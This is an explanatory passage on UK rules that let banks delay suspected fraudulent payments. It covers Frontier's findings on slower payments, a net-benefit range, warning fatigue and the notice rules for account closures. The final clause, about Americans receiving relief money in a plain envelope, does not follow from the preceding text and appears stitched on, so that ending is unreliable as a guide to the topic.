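UK law makes banks pay for one kind of false alarm, the delay of a genuine payment. Since 30 October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the customer ordered it. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges. That would cover a late fee on rent, but not the loss of a flat that was let to someone else because of the delay.

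Frontier found that stronger controls had made some payments slower or harder, especially transfers abroad, cryptocurrency purchases and payments by potentially vulnerable customers. Migrants who send money to relatives abroad could therefore face more questions, even though the refund rule doesn't cover international transfers. Vulnerable customers may also face more questions, because a bank can't refuse them a refund for carelessness.

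Frontier saw little evidence of serious wider harm from these delays, but it did not estimate their cost. The regulator had earlier forecast a cost to consumers of £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that from Frontier's most cautious estimate of the rule's net benefit gives a result between a £29 million loss and a £2 million gain. This range leaves out the distress the rule avoided and any growth in fraud it prevented.

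Repeated warnings may also do harm. Banks strengthened their customer warnings, among other controls, and people who see one before every payment may learn to click past it or grow suspicious of the bank's real messages. The UK rule discourages blanket warnings to some extent, because a generic warning does not help a bank refuse a claim.

The most drastic way for a bank to avoid future claims is to close a customer's account. Some of those Frontier consulted feared that firms would stop serving higher-risk customers, but Frontier found no clear evidence of material harm to the market in the first year. For contracts agreed since 28 April 2026, UK law usually requires a payment firm to give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. A person who can't find another account in that time may have to rely on cheques and prepaid cards,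 like many of the Americans whose relief money arrived in a plain envelope.
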